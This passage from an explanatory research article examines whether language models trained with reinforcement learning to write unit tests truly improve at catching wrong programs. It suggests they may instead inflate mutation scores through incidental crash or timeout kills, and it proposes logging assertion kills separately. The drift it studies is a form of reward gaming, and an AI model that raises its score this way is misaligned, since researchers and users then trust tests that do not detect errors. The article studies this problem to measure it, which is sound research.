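Ockhamareto's tests also caught more real mistakes. On a set of programming contest problems, they rejected 44.6% of the wrong programs people had submitted, up from 11.6% before training. Better assertions can't explain the whole increase, because many of the untrained model's tests didn't work at all and some of the wrong programs may have crashed.

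The results for MIST-RL are less reassuring. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems, its tests killed 74.0% of mutants, compared with 45.5% for CodeRM-8B, the model it was built on. But when Zhu and colleagues used each model's tests to choose the best of ten candidate programs, they got a correct program for 80 problems with MIST-RL and 75 with CodeRM-8B. With 20 candidates, the numbers were 103 and 101.

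Incidental kills could produce this pattern, because they raise the mutation score without helping to recognise a wrong answer. But other explanations are possible. Only 70% of the problems had a correct program among the ten candidates, which limited how much any tests could help. Some of MIST-RL's tests were also wrong and may have rejected correct programs.

### How to measure drift

Researchers could settle the question by recording assertion kills and incidental kills separately during training. The raw score can't show the difference, as these invented figures illustrate:

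| Share of all mutants | Before training | After training, model A | After training, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed by an assertion | 25% | 45% | 20% |
| Killed only incidentally | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| Raw mutation score | 40% | 60% | 60% |

Both models improve by the same amount on the raw score, but only model B has drifted.

The measurement would need a fixed set of functions and mutants that the model never trains on. At regular intervals, the researchers would have the model write tests for these functions, run every test on every mutant, and record whether each failure came from an assertion, an exception or a timeout. Stopping at the first failing test could make the result depend on the order of the tests.

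They would also need to account for an increase in the number of working tests. For Ockhamareto, the share of tests that passed on the reference program rose from 27.6% to 68.8%, which would increase both kinds of kill. Dividing each count by the number of mutants that the tests reached would remove much of this effect.

A second model, trained in the same way but rewarded only for assertion kills, would show whether the crashes in the reward caused the change. Mohsin and colleagues have already trained such a pair, and their software can log the two kinds of kill separately. In one published example, assertions caught all eight faulty versions and crashes caught none. Reporting both counts for each model throughout training would provide most of the missing evidence.
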